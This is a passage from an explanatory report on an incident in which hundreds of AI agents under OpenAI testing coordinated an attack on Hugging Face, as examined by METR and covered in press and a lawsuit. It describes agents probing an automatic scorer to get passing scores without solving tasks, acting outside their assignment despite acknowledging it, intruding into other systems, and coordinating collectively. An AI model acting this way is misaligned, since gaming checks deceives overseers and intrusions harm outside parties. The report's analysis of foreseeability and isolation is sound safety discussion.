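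METR found that about 1,200 agents had managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to get passing scores without solving the tasks. Some agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

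This account has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined a single week. The records were so long that they had to have AI systems do much of the reading, and METR says these systems are often unreliable. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry, and that the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months.

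People disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also considers it "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

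Delangue and Bonta could both be right, because they describe the event at different levels of detail. People could have foreseen that some agent would try to raise its score in an unintended way, since learning agents had exploited faults in simulators years before. Bonta also pointed out, according to CBS News, that OpenAI itself had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would divide up the work and choose this particular company.

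OpenAI could have prevented the attack without predicting those details if it had isolated the agents effectively. Effective isolation guarantees limits on what a system's outputs can reach. OpenAI has also acknowledged that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The incident is strong evidence that trained systems can act against their developers' intentions in ways that nobody specified. It is much weaker evidence that training gave them new abilities. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it expected them to have some, and METR did not compare the agents with the same models before reinforcement learning. But METR did find that the agents reached some goals together that they could not have reached alone. A developer who tests agents one at a time can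 therefore measure each one accurately and still underestimate what a group can do.
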